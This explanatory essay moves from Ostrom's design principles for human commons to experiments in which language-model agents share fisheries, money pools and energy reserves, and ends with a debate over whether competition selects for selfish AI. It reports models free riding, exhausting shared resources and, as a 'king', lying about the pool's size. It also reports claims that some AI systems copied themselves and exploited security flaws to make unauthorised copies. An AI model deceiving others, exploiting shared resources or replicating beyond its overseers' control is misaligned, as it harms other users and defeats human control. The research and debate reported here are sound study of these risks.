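The farmers who share irrigation canals around Valencia, Spain, keep separate farms and incomes and restrain only their use of water. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used them as one of her main cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She compared communities that had managed a shared resource for at least a century with others that had failed, and identified eight "design principles" that the successful ones shared.

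| Ostrom's principle | How the farmers of Valencia apply it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only certain plots of land have a right to canal water |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Farmers take water in turn, and turns change in a drought |
| Users help to make the rules | Farmers on each canal elect its officials |
| Monitoring | Guards patrol the canals, and farmers watch each other |
| Graduated sanctions | Fines depend on the offence and are usually modest |
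| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Canal officials hear cases in public every Thursday |
| Freedom to organise | The state recognises the farmers' water court |
| Several layers of organisation | Each canal runs itself, and the canals coordinate in a drought |

The rotation makes monitoring easy. When a farmer's turn comes, he opens his gate and takes as much water as his crops need, provided he doesn't waste it. The next farmer is usually waiting nearby and has a selfish reason to watch, because every extra minute delays his own turn. The first farmer is equally keen that his neighbour doesn't start early. Because both watch out of self-interest, the system largely avoids second-order free riding.

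A drought strains the rules more, because taking water out of turn can then save a harvest. The officials respond by shortening turns and prioritising the crops that need water most. Small fines are enough for most offences because a farmer will face the same neighbours and court next year.

Ostrom drew the principles from communities she already knew had lasted, so they needed testing on other cases. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás tested them in a 2010 review of 91 studies. They found the principles well supported but proposed splitting three of them. For example, they separated rules about who may use a resource, such as a forest, from clear boundaries around the resource itself, because a community can have one without the other.

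The review makes it unlikely that Ostrom's principles fit only a few hand-picked villages. But researchers are more likely to find and write about a commons that has an organisation to study than one that collapsed before anyone documented it. Prosperous, trusting villages may also set up elections and courts more easily, in which case having these institutions is partly a result of success. And the Valencian farmers' institutions have not had to outcompete a more selfish group drawing on the same canals, because their boundaries keep such a group out.

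### When outsiders can enter

Maine's sea urchin fishery lacked that protection. Harbor gangs defended the lobster grounds but had no similar control over urchins, which nobody there fished on a large scale until Japanese demand made them valuable in the late 1980s. Divers could move along the coast and strip one bed after another. The catch peaked in 1993 and then collapsed.

The ecologist Fikret Berkes and colleagues (2006) call such fishers "roving bandits". They argue that new markets can develop so quickly that a stock is gone before local people can agree on rules. Maynard Smith identified the same condition for animals, and it also applies to the fast cell that always finds fresh sugar.

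The lobstermen and the urchin divers worked off the same coast, so local character probably doesn't explain the contrast. Lobstermen had spent generations defending territories before they adopted trap limits, while the urchin boom lasted only a few years.

### When whole clans disappear

In all these cases, groups survive, change or close, and when they close, most of their members carry on elsewhere. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) collected ethnographers' records of warfare and group extinction in New Guinea to look for evidence of a harsher process in Boyd and Richerson's models, in which groups with unhelpful norms die out and other groups take their land.

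Turchin summarises their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans disappeared in a 25-year generation. Across the New Guinean peoples in the study, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%.

A simple calculation turns these rates into a time scale. Suppose one group in 50 has a helpful norm, only groups without it die out, and a randomly chosen surviving group resettles each empty territory.

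| Groups lost per generation | Time for the norm to double at first | Time to spread from 2% to 90% of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 1,070 years | 9,400 years |
| 16.7% | 95 years | 830 years |
| 31.3% | 46 years | 410 years |

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson similarly estimated that a single trait would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread. They concluded that group extinction is too slow to explain rapid cultural change, though it could contribute to changes over millennia. Boyd and colleagues' later simulation used an annual extinction rate of 1.5%, which equals about 31% per generation, the top of the range in New Guinea. At the median New Guinea rate, the norm in the simulation would have spread about half as fast.

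Even these times are too short, because the calculation assumes that every extinction removes a group without the norm, and clans with good norms also lose wars. The records show how often clans disappeared, but frequent extinction selects for a norm only if the norm affects which clans survive. Survival might depend on skill in fighting rather than restraint in using land.

Turchin adds that clans are the wrong groups to count. Neighbouring clans share a language and much of their culture, so when one defeats another, the two often have much the same norms. Larger groups differ more but seldom die out, as suggested by the more than 1,000 languages that survive on the island. He attributes their survival to mountains and forests, which keep wars small.

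Most members of a defeated clan also survive and scatter to clans where they have relatives, bringing their habits with them. If they are few and their hosts' norms are strong, they will probably conform, and the defeated clan's norms will disappear. If many arrive at once, they could change their hosts' norms instead.

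## AI agents sharing one resource or public good

Researchers can give the same group of language-model agents the same simulated lake dozens of times and change only one rule, which they can't do with a real kibbutz or fishing village. The agents have no families to feed and no past as neighbours, so the results are evidence about these programs and only indirectly about people.

In 2017, before language models could take part in such experiments, Julien Pérolat and colleagues tested programs on a shared resource using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Such a program has to learn from its own rewards that a shared stock can run out, whereas a language model starts with whatever its training text contained about overfishing.

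### A month on the lake

Several later studies build on GovSim, a simulation that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, for up to 12 months. Each month goes as follows:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. The agents discuss the state of the lake and what to do about it.
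3. Each agent reflects on the discussion and stores what it may need later.
4. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes.

When the lake is full, the agents can catch 50 tonnes a month between them, or 10 each, indefinitely. If each catches 11 instead, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tonnes to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fish run out in the fourth month.

Most groups of language models exhausted the lake. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, attributes most of these failures to an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of a catch. But agents might also overfish when they know the limit, if each calculates that it will keep the extra tonne while everyone shares the loss. Or they might all be willing to hold back but fail to agree on how much each can take. The result is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires further tests.

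### Knowing the limit and ignoring it

Borah separately tested what models understand about a shared resource and what they do with it. In the game, four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each can normally take up to $30 a round, and whatever they leave doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool is gone. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the whole group leaves.

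In the basic version, all four choose at the same time. In the second, one of the four is a boss, who chooses last after seeing what the others took. In the third, a king chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it. Borah ran each version five times per model. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

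| | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The boss can take no more than anyone else, so letting one agent choose last was enough to ruin several groups. Borah tested five more models. Compared with groups of equals, the survival rate across all eleven models was 34.5% lower with a boss, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

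Ignorance doesn't explain these collapses. Borah also gave six of the models sets of 50 questions about the game. All six predicted the pool's regrowth almost perfectly, and at least 92% of the time they chose to harvest sustainably for a higher total rather than take everything now. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in every answer, yet its groups collapsed almost at once under a king. o4-mini recognised every false announcement in the questions, but its groups lasted about one round when the king could lie.

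Selfishness doesn't fully explain them either. Suppose the three subjects take $15 each. A king who takes the remaining $75 earns $25 once. If he takes only $15, he earns $20, but the pool refills and he can earn the same again next round. A selfish king who thought ahead would hold back until the last round and then take everything. GPT-4o's king did roughly this in a run that Borah shows in detail, taking very little at first and a large share at the end. Most of the other kings destroyed the pool, even though preserving it would have earned them more.

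### Free riding with reasons

Selfish calculation is easier to identify in a public goods game, where no stock can run out. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between a community with sanctions and one without, as Gürerk and colleagues had done with students. The payoffs were the same, so each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if no one contributed. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. They could not talk, but they saw what everyone had contributed, earned and spent on sanctions.

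Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the table, a free rider is an agent that contributes 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens. The last column again shows how far earnings fell below what contributions alone would have produced.

| | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose sanctions | Earnings | Lost to punishment |
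|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary models** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 | 1.9 |
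| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The ordinary models contributed more, and none of them free rode. In the o1-mini groups, contributions fell towards zero. One o1-mini agent wrote that without sanctions, giving nothing maximised its own payoff, which is correct for a single round. Agents in groups with declining cooperation were much more likely to give this kind of reason, while agents in cooperative groups wrote about raising everyone's earnings. The instructions mentioned neither aim. These explanations are only suggestive, because the reason a model writes down may not be what produced its choice.

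The study's title claims more than the table supports. o1-mini fits the title best. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort also free rode often, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run of each. At low and medium effort, o3-mini rarely free rode and mostly gave about half its endowment whatever happened.

Groups that contributed more did not always earn more. GPT-4o contributed 5 fewer tokens per round than Llama but earned slightly more, because it hardly ever punished anyone. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed almost as much as GPT-4o, but punished each other so heavily that they earned less than a group of pure free riders would have. All the models used rewards more than punishment, whereas the students had punished more than they rewarded. Rewards don't reduce the group's total earnings, but they deter free riders less than punishment does.

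### A reserve that nobody discusses

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied a resource whose users could not talk to each other. Four copies of one model each manage the electricity of one household. Each household has spare power by day but needs more at night than it has stored, and it can draw the rest from a shared reserve. Like the fish in the earlier lake model, the reserve regrows fastest when half full. The researchers tell each agent to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. They also warn it that heavy use of the reserve can reduce what the reserve provides later, but they don't ask it to preserve the reserve.

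The four households together need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied how fast the reserve regrew and ran each combination ten times. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average over 24 rounds.

| Most the reserve can regrow per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
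| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The models preserved the reserve only when this required no sacrifice. In the scarcest condition, they practically emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The households together needed only 1.83 kWh a night more than the reserve could replenish. They could have closed this gap by switching off some appliances to save about 0.46 kWh each, less than 5% of the 10 kWh each used at night. Instead they kept drawing, and over 90% of the electricity they later had to take from the public grid fell in the second half of the run.

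Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that four selfish players would preserve the reserve in every condition if they were patient enough to value the next round at 95% of the present one. At 90%, they would drain it about as far as the models did. The groups of models behaved like impatient players, but they could also have planned poorly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows, or failed to anticipate what the other households would take. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Letting the households talk would test the last one, but talking didn't save most groups in GovSim.

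### Choosing a leader

A leader can propose one plan for everybody, which should help most when agents are willing to hold back but don't know by how much. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. Their main groups have eight agents, including four candidates instructed to play characters ranging from altruistic to competitive. At the start of each cycle, the candidates present plans and the other four agents vote. The winning plan isn't binding, and everyone fishes in private. The winner then reports on the catch and opens the discussion. The lake is harder to judge than in the original GovSim because the fish multiply by a random factor between one and three.

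Over all their simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. Faulkner and colleagues also tried groups with a single permanent leader. These are the results for GPT-4o with instructions to be honest:

| | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Total catch |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent leader, prosocial | 5.8 | 221 |
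| Permanent leader, altruistic | 5.2 | 182 |
| Elected leader, average | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent leader, individualistic | 3.2 | 165 |
| No leader | 1.9 | 118 |
| Permanent leader, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

Groups that held elections did worse than groups with the best permanent leader but much better than groups with the worst, so the main benefit of elections may be protection against a permanent bad leader. Voters mostly chose prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive candidates often got no votes. But the losers stayed in the group and kept fishing. In groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates caught about 11 tonnes a cycle, compared with a fair and sustainable share of about 6 tonnes when the lake was full.

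The leaderless groups contain only agents with neutral instructions, while the groups with leaders also include agents that the researchers told to be altruistic, prosocial or competitive. Part of the difference in results could therefore come from the mix of agents rather than from having a leader.

Leaders mattered even more in groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents. Without a leader, every group emptied the lake in the first cycle. Groups with elected leaders survived 5.6 of the six cycles on average, but many of their members were too cautious and gave up food they could safely have eaten. Prosocial candidates caught between 1.2 and 1.8 tonnes a cycle, when a full lake could sustain about 2.5 tonnes per agent.

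### Laws that agents write themselves

In the long-lasting commons that Ostrom studied, the users helped make the rules. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave GovSim's five fishers this power. An agent can propose a law written as a short computer program. Software tests the law and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move fish between members and a common treasury, or expel a member.

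Each agent needs 7 fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings left starves and drops out for good. Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, on three kinds of lake. The last two columns show how often the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
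| Declining | Falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatally scarce | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

On the abundant lake, the agents mostly needed to limit their catches, and writing laws seems to have helped, but the gain of 22.5 percentage points is uncertain. A difference this large would arise by chance 3.5% of the time in a single comparison, but Rehm made six comparisons, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21%.

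On the scarcest lake, catch limits can't keep everyone fed, because 28 fish feed only four agents. The group must either have savings or lose a member. Agents often proposed expulsions but seldom approved them. Across all three lakes, 17% of proposals had a preview that named someone to be expelled, and voters passed 1.6% of these. On the scarcest lake, 91 of the 118 such proposals would have expelled at least two agents at once, which was more than necessary because a well-kept lake could have fed four.

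To find out why voters refused, Rehm held new votes on variants of an expulsion law from one of the runs. When the preview named a victim who would leave immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. This rose to 55% when the law would expel someone only in a later round, so that the preview showed no victim. Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion when explaining their vote, so failing to notice it doesn't fully explain the higher support. Self-interest played a part, since naming the future victim cut support by 39 percentage points if it was the voter but by 5.5 points if it was someone else.

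Letting the models reason at greater length and starting the group with 100 fish in the treasury each raised survival without starvation on the scarcest lake from 2.5% to 27.5%. Longer reasoning led the models to propose and pass more expulsions, and all 11 successful groups had shrunk. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The lake falls at most 7 fish short of what five agents need in a round, so the reserve would cover about 14 of the worst rounds. A dictator who could pass laws without a vote raised survival only to 15%, a difference that could be due to chance.

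### Making cooperation pay

The agents in Rehm's study had to invent their rules, but game theorists already know several that make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. *CoopEval* (2026), by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, compares four of them with language models. The doubling game for four players shows how they can work:

- **Repetition.** The players meet again and can stop contributing if someone withholds, as in the repeated game described earlier.
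- **Reputation.** Players change partners but can look up how a new partner has behaved. A free rider then loses future contributions from strangers as well as from the people he let down.
- **Mediators.** Players can hand their decision to a third party, which contributes for them only if all four have done so and otherwise withholds. If the other three use the mediator, a player who joins them gets 2, while one who stays out gets at most 1.
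- **Contracts.** The players agree in advance that anyone who withholds must pay each of the others 0.2. This makes free riding unprofitable, just as the fine of 0.6 did in the earlier example.

Repetition and reputation encourage cooperation only if players think ahead and expect others to respond. The contract makes contributing the best choice whatever the others do, even for a player who considers only the current round. Rehm counts CoopEval among the studies in which models that are more capable or reason better cooperate less. If these models defect because they calculate well, changing the payoffs should change their behaviour. But someone has to enforce the contract, and agents that misjudge how much a lake can sustain would write the wrong limit into it.

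### One persuasive teammate

One agent might also persuade the others to cooperate. In *You Only Align Once* (2026), Hsing, Zheng and colleagues tested this with a game between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discusses whether to cooperate with the other and then decides by majority vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it loses 6 and the other gains 6. In some rounds, these points are multiplied.

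Hsing and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on cooperative arguments produced by a larger model. They placed a trained copy, which they call a seed, among untrained copies. They also tested seeds that could state their recommendation but not argue for it.

| Seeds in a team of five | Team cooperates, seeds argue | Team cooperates, seeds don't argue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – |
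| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

Hsing and colleagues conclude that the seeds' arguments persuade the others, which is probably part of the explanation. The last column suggests that writing out the case for cooperation also kept the seeds themselves cooperative. Three votes decide, so a team with three or four seeds that always voted to cooperate would cooperate every time. Without arguments, these teams cooperated only half the time, so their seeds must often have voted to defect.

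Some of the effect remained after the seeds were removed. When untrained copies replaced the three seeds in teams that had reached 100% cooperation, cooperation fell to 82.5%, compared with 25% in teams that never had a seed. In a public goods game, one seed raised the other agents' contributions by about an eighth, and four seeds raised them by a quarter. Arguments can also spread defection. In teams of another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a single seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation from 62% to 13%.

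Seeds had less influence when they could talk to only one agent at a time. In a simulation where 100 agents meet in pairs to trade, neutral agents completed 35% of trades among themselves with no seeds, 30% when seeds were 40% of the population, and 38% when seeds were half. A persuasive minority therefore seems to need a meeting where it can address everyone at once.

### Prompts and model versions

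Groups of equal GPT-4o agents preserved the shared pool in every run of Borah's study, but leaderless GPT-4o groups exhausted the lake in Faulkner and colleagues' study after about two of six cycles. The rules probably explain much of the difference. Borah's agents could take at most $30 each and earned money from what they left, while Faulkner and colleagues' agents had no catch limit and faced unpredictable regrowth.

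A single sentence in the prompt can matter even more. Rehm asked agents on the scarcest lake to vote on a law that would expel them. With no added sentence, 34% of votes were in favour. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and adding one about acting in one's own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Some results depend less on the setup. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the payoffs and rewrote the game as a story for two of their models, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected.

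The effect of reasoning also varies. It was associated with free riding in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment but helped Rehm's groups survive scarcity. In the energy study, more reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but did not improve GPT's or Grok's results. "Selfish" is therefore a fair description of o1-mini in early 2025, but not of reasoning models in general. Several of the studies also used small or older models, and companies replace their models every few months.

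Most of these experiments used self-play, in which every player is a copy of the same model. A cooperative model therefore meets only cooperators, which is perfect assortment. If an agent that contributed nothing joined six Llama agents that each contributed their average of 18.7 tokens, it would earn about 66 tokens a round and they would each earn about 47, before any rewards or punishments. Llama agents rarely punished each other, and self-play can't show whether they would punish this newcomer.

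## AI agents when the successful are copied

Outside the laboratory, people choose among many AI assistants and will probably keep whichever seems to do best for them. If assistants that exploit others earn more for their users, those assistants could spread even if most people would be better off without them.

### The argument that selection favours selfish AI

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will make the most influential AI systems selfish. The argument runs roughly as follows:

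1. Natural selection acts on anything that varies, resembles earlier versions of itself and spreads at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies customise them, build new versions from old ones and drop the ones that perform badly.
2. Competition between companies and between armies will make this selection strong. Anyone who gives up performance for the sake of safety loses ground to rivals who don't.
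3. Selection usually favours selfish variants. An agent with the instruction "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the instruction "don't get caught", so the second will tend to get better results.
4. The mechanisms that produce altruism in nature won't protect people. AI systems have a reason to return favours only while people have something to offer, and they resemble each other much more than they resemble us.

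If all four steps hold, selfish systems will spread even if some developers build altruistic ones. Hendrycks doesn't think this is inevitable. He proposes better training objectives, internal checks on a system's plans, and institutions that restrain competition.

"Selfish" here covers any behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A program that puts a clerk out of work can count as selfish even if it does exactly what its owner wants. This unusually broad definition makes the third step easier to defend, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds, since some "selfish" systems would be obedient tools.

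The fourth step is compatible with AI systems cooperating with each other. Hendrycks expects that they might, and that AI-only groups would outcompete mixed groups once people no longer add anything. In that case, the winning cooperative group would exclude people.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Developers and customers decide which AI systems survive, and they can plan ahead, whereas nobody decides which wild animals breed. Boudry and Friederich compare this to breeding domestic animals for traits such as docility. Even a ruthless market might then favour obedient systems over selfish ones. They agree that systems which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry also grants that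 Darwinian selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures in software, as it does in living things.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that they exaggerate how close the ecosystem scenarios are.

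In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders of complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They add that some AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and that some have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but argue that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

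The two sides therefore agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous and disagree mainly about how near it is. Müller and colleagues add that the stakes are too high for governments to wait until that question is settled. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce. But regulators would need to know when a system has become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems is hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds.

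Domestication also protects people only if breeders select for the right thing. A customer who picks the assistant that earns him the most doesn't consider the costs to everyone else. That makes him more like the commercial breeders whose hens became deadlier to each other than like Muir, who judged hens by how their whole group did.

### A market that paid for short answers

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show that much depends on what buyers pay for. They simulated markets of 20 agents that solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

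Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 per round for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a prompt that a language model had rewritten from the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rules, so no agent could plan to exploit them.

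| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the difference. In the market where wrong answers cost 500, an agent made a profit only if it was right more than 80% of the time. In the market where tokens cost money, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that used fewer than 100 made a profit even if every answer was wrong. By the end, some agents in this market had prompts with instructions to be "a silent calculator" and show no reasoning. These models make more mistakes when they don't write out their working, so selection for brevity led to more wrong answers.

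In the version without payments, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy and token use still seemed to rise, though with ten runs this could be due to chance. If the rise is real, the model that rewrites the prompts tends to make them more careful, and selection for brevity also had to overcome this tendency.

Like a thrifty group, the frugal agents survived by spending less, but they saved on the work their customers were paying for. A thrifty baker saves on his own consumption and uses the money to bake more bread. Frugality that keeps an agent in business therefore doesn't always benefit anyone else.

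The experiment supports parts of both arguments about AI evolution. Selection produced accurate agents in one market, as Boudry and Friederich would expect when buyers reward what they want. In the other market it produced useless agents, though none had a selfish aim, which fits Hendrycks's broad definition of selfishness. In practice, many customers would notice that nine answers in ten were wrong and stop paying, so the risk is greatest where nobody checks the work. The agents also never shared a resource or dealt with each other, so the experiment can't show whether selection favours restraint.

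### Copying the assistant that earns more

Willis and colleagues simulated agents that affect each other. They asked three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude. The instructions for collective strategies used words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and those for selfish strategies used words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game.

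There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods.** This is the doubling game, in groups of 4 or 64.
- **Collective risk.** Each member can keep 1 unit or contribute it to prevent a disaster. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives 2.
- **Common pool.** A greedy member takes twice as much of the stock as a restrained one. If everyone is restrained, the stock recovers fully after each round. If everyone is greedy, it is gone after the first.

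The strategies could respond to how many members had cooperated in the previous round, but not to who they were.

A population of 512 simulated users then went through the following steps again and again:

1. The users' assistants play in randomly formed groups until each has played four games.
2. Each user compares earnings with one other user and may copy that user's model and attitude.
3. Occasionally, a user's model or attitude changes at random. The chance is 0.25% for each.
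4. Anyone who has changed receives a new strategy written by the new model with the new attitude. Users don't copy the strategy itself, because most people don't know exactly what their assistant does.

The probability of copying in the second step is

1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is how much more the other user earned, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. A user who earned 0.4 and meets one who earned 0.6 switches 55% of the time. If their positions were reversed, he would switch 45% of the time. This is a weak preference for success, but it can add up over the 2,000 generations of a simulation.

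The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% when the players' total earnings are the lowest the game allows and 100% when they are the highest.

| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
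| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

If users copied others regardless of earnings, about half of users would have the collective attitude. Selection therefore worked against that attitude in five of the six cases and slightly favoured it in one. In groups of 64, selfish assistants took over in all three games. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributes would score 24% in the collective risk game, so the 23% there does not indicate partial success.

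Welfare also depended on which model users copied. In the common-pool game with groups of 4, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, split almost equally between the two attitudes. Gemini's strategies did well in such groups whatever the mix of attitudes, so the many selfish users did little damage. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies also cooperated much more than the other models' until the last round. Groups made up entirely of selfish GPT strategies earned close to the minimum, yet when groups had 64 members, copying successful users spread these strategies to 65% of the population.

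### Why group size matters

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. A random group of 4 sometimes consists entirely of collective assistants, which almost never happens in a large group. If an all-collective group does much better than other groups, users will copy its members.

Random grouping would not be enough if the doubling game lasted only one round, because contributing would always leave an assistant 0.5 worse off. Over 20 rounds, though, an assistant can stop contributing if others don't. Suppose the population consists of free riders and conditional contributors, who contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else does.

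| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from contributing in the first round | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| Later gain if the whole group contributes | 19 | 19 |
| Share of the population at which conditional contributors earn as much as free riders | 30% | 95% |

For example, if half the population are conditional contributors, one in eight of them will be in a group of 4 with three others like them. These earn 40 over the whole game, about twice as much as anyone else, which more than makes up for the first-round losses of the other conditional contributors. In a group of 64, the chance that a conditional contributor's 63 companions are all of the same type is less than one in a billion billion.

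Claude and GPT wrote more forgiving strategies than Gemini did. In groups of four, their strategies collectively behaved roughly as if they kept contributing when at least one other member did, while Gemini's were closer to requiring all three others to contribute. Forgiving strategies can keep cooperation going in a mixed group, but they also let free riders share the benefits for many rounds.

In the collective-risk game, a single contribution is also less likely to decide the outcome in a large group. If each of the other members contributes with probability one half, the chance that it does is 38% in a group of 4 and 10% in a group of 64.

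The number of games users played before comparing earnings had little effect on the results. How strongly earnings influenced copying mattered more, but large groups remained riskier. The simulations leave out communication between assistants, reputations, brand loyalty and the effort of switching. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as a warning about where copying could lead, without claiming to predict how quickly.

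### A fund against disaster

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the collective-risk game in which withholding is riskier. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, each contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability.

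A fair share is 20 units. If the risk of disaster is 90%, players who all contribute their fair share keep 20 each, while players who contribute nothing keep 4 on average. At a risk of 10%, players who contribute nothing keep 36 on average, so they would be worse off saving the group. The two options are equally good at a risk of 50%.

The table shows what happened when six copies of one model played together at 11 risk levels from 0% to 100%.

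| | Contribution when there is no risk | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |
| Best possible | 0.0 | – | 25.5 |

All the models except Grok contributed about the same amount at every risk level above zero. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and then nothing in the last, so its groups missed a target they had nearly reached. Grok kept contributing after the target had been reached.

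People respond to the risk much more than the models do. In the original experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Three of the models did better than people when the risk was high, but they also paid for protection that was not worth buying.

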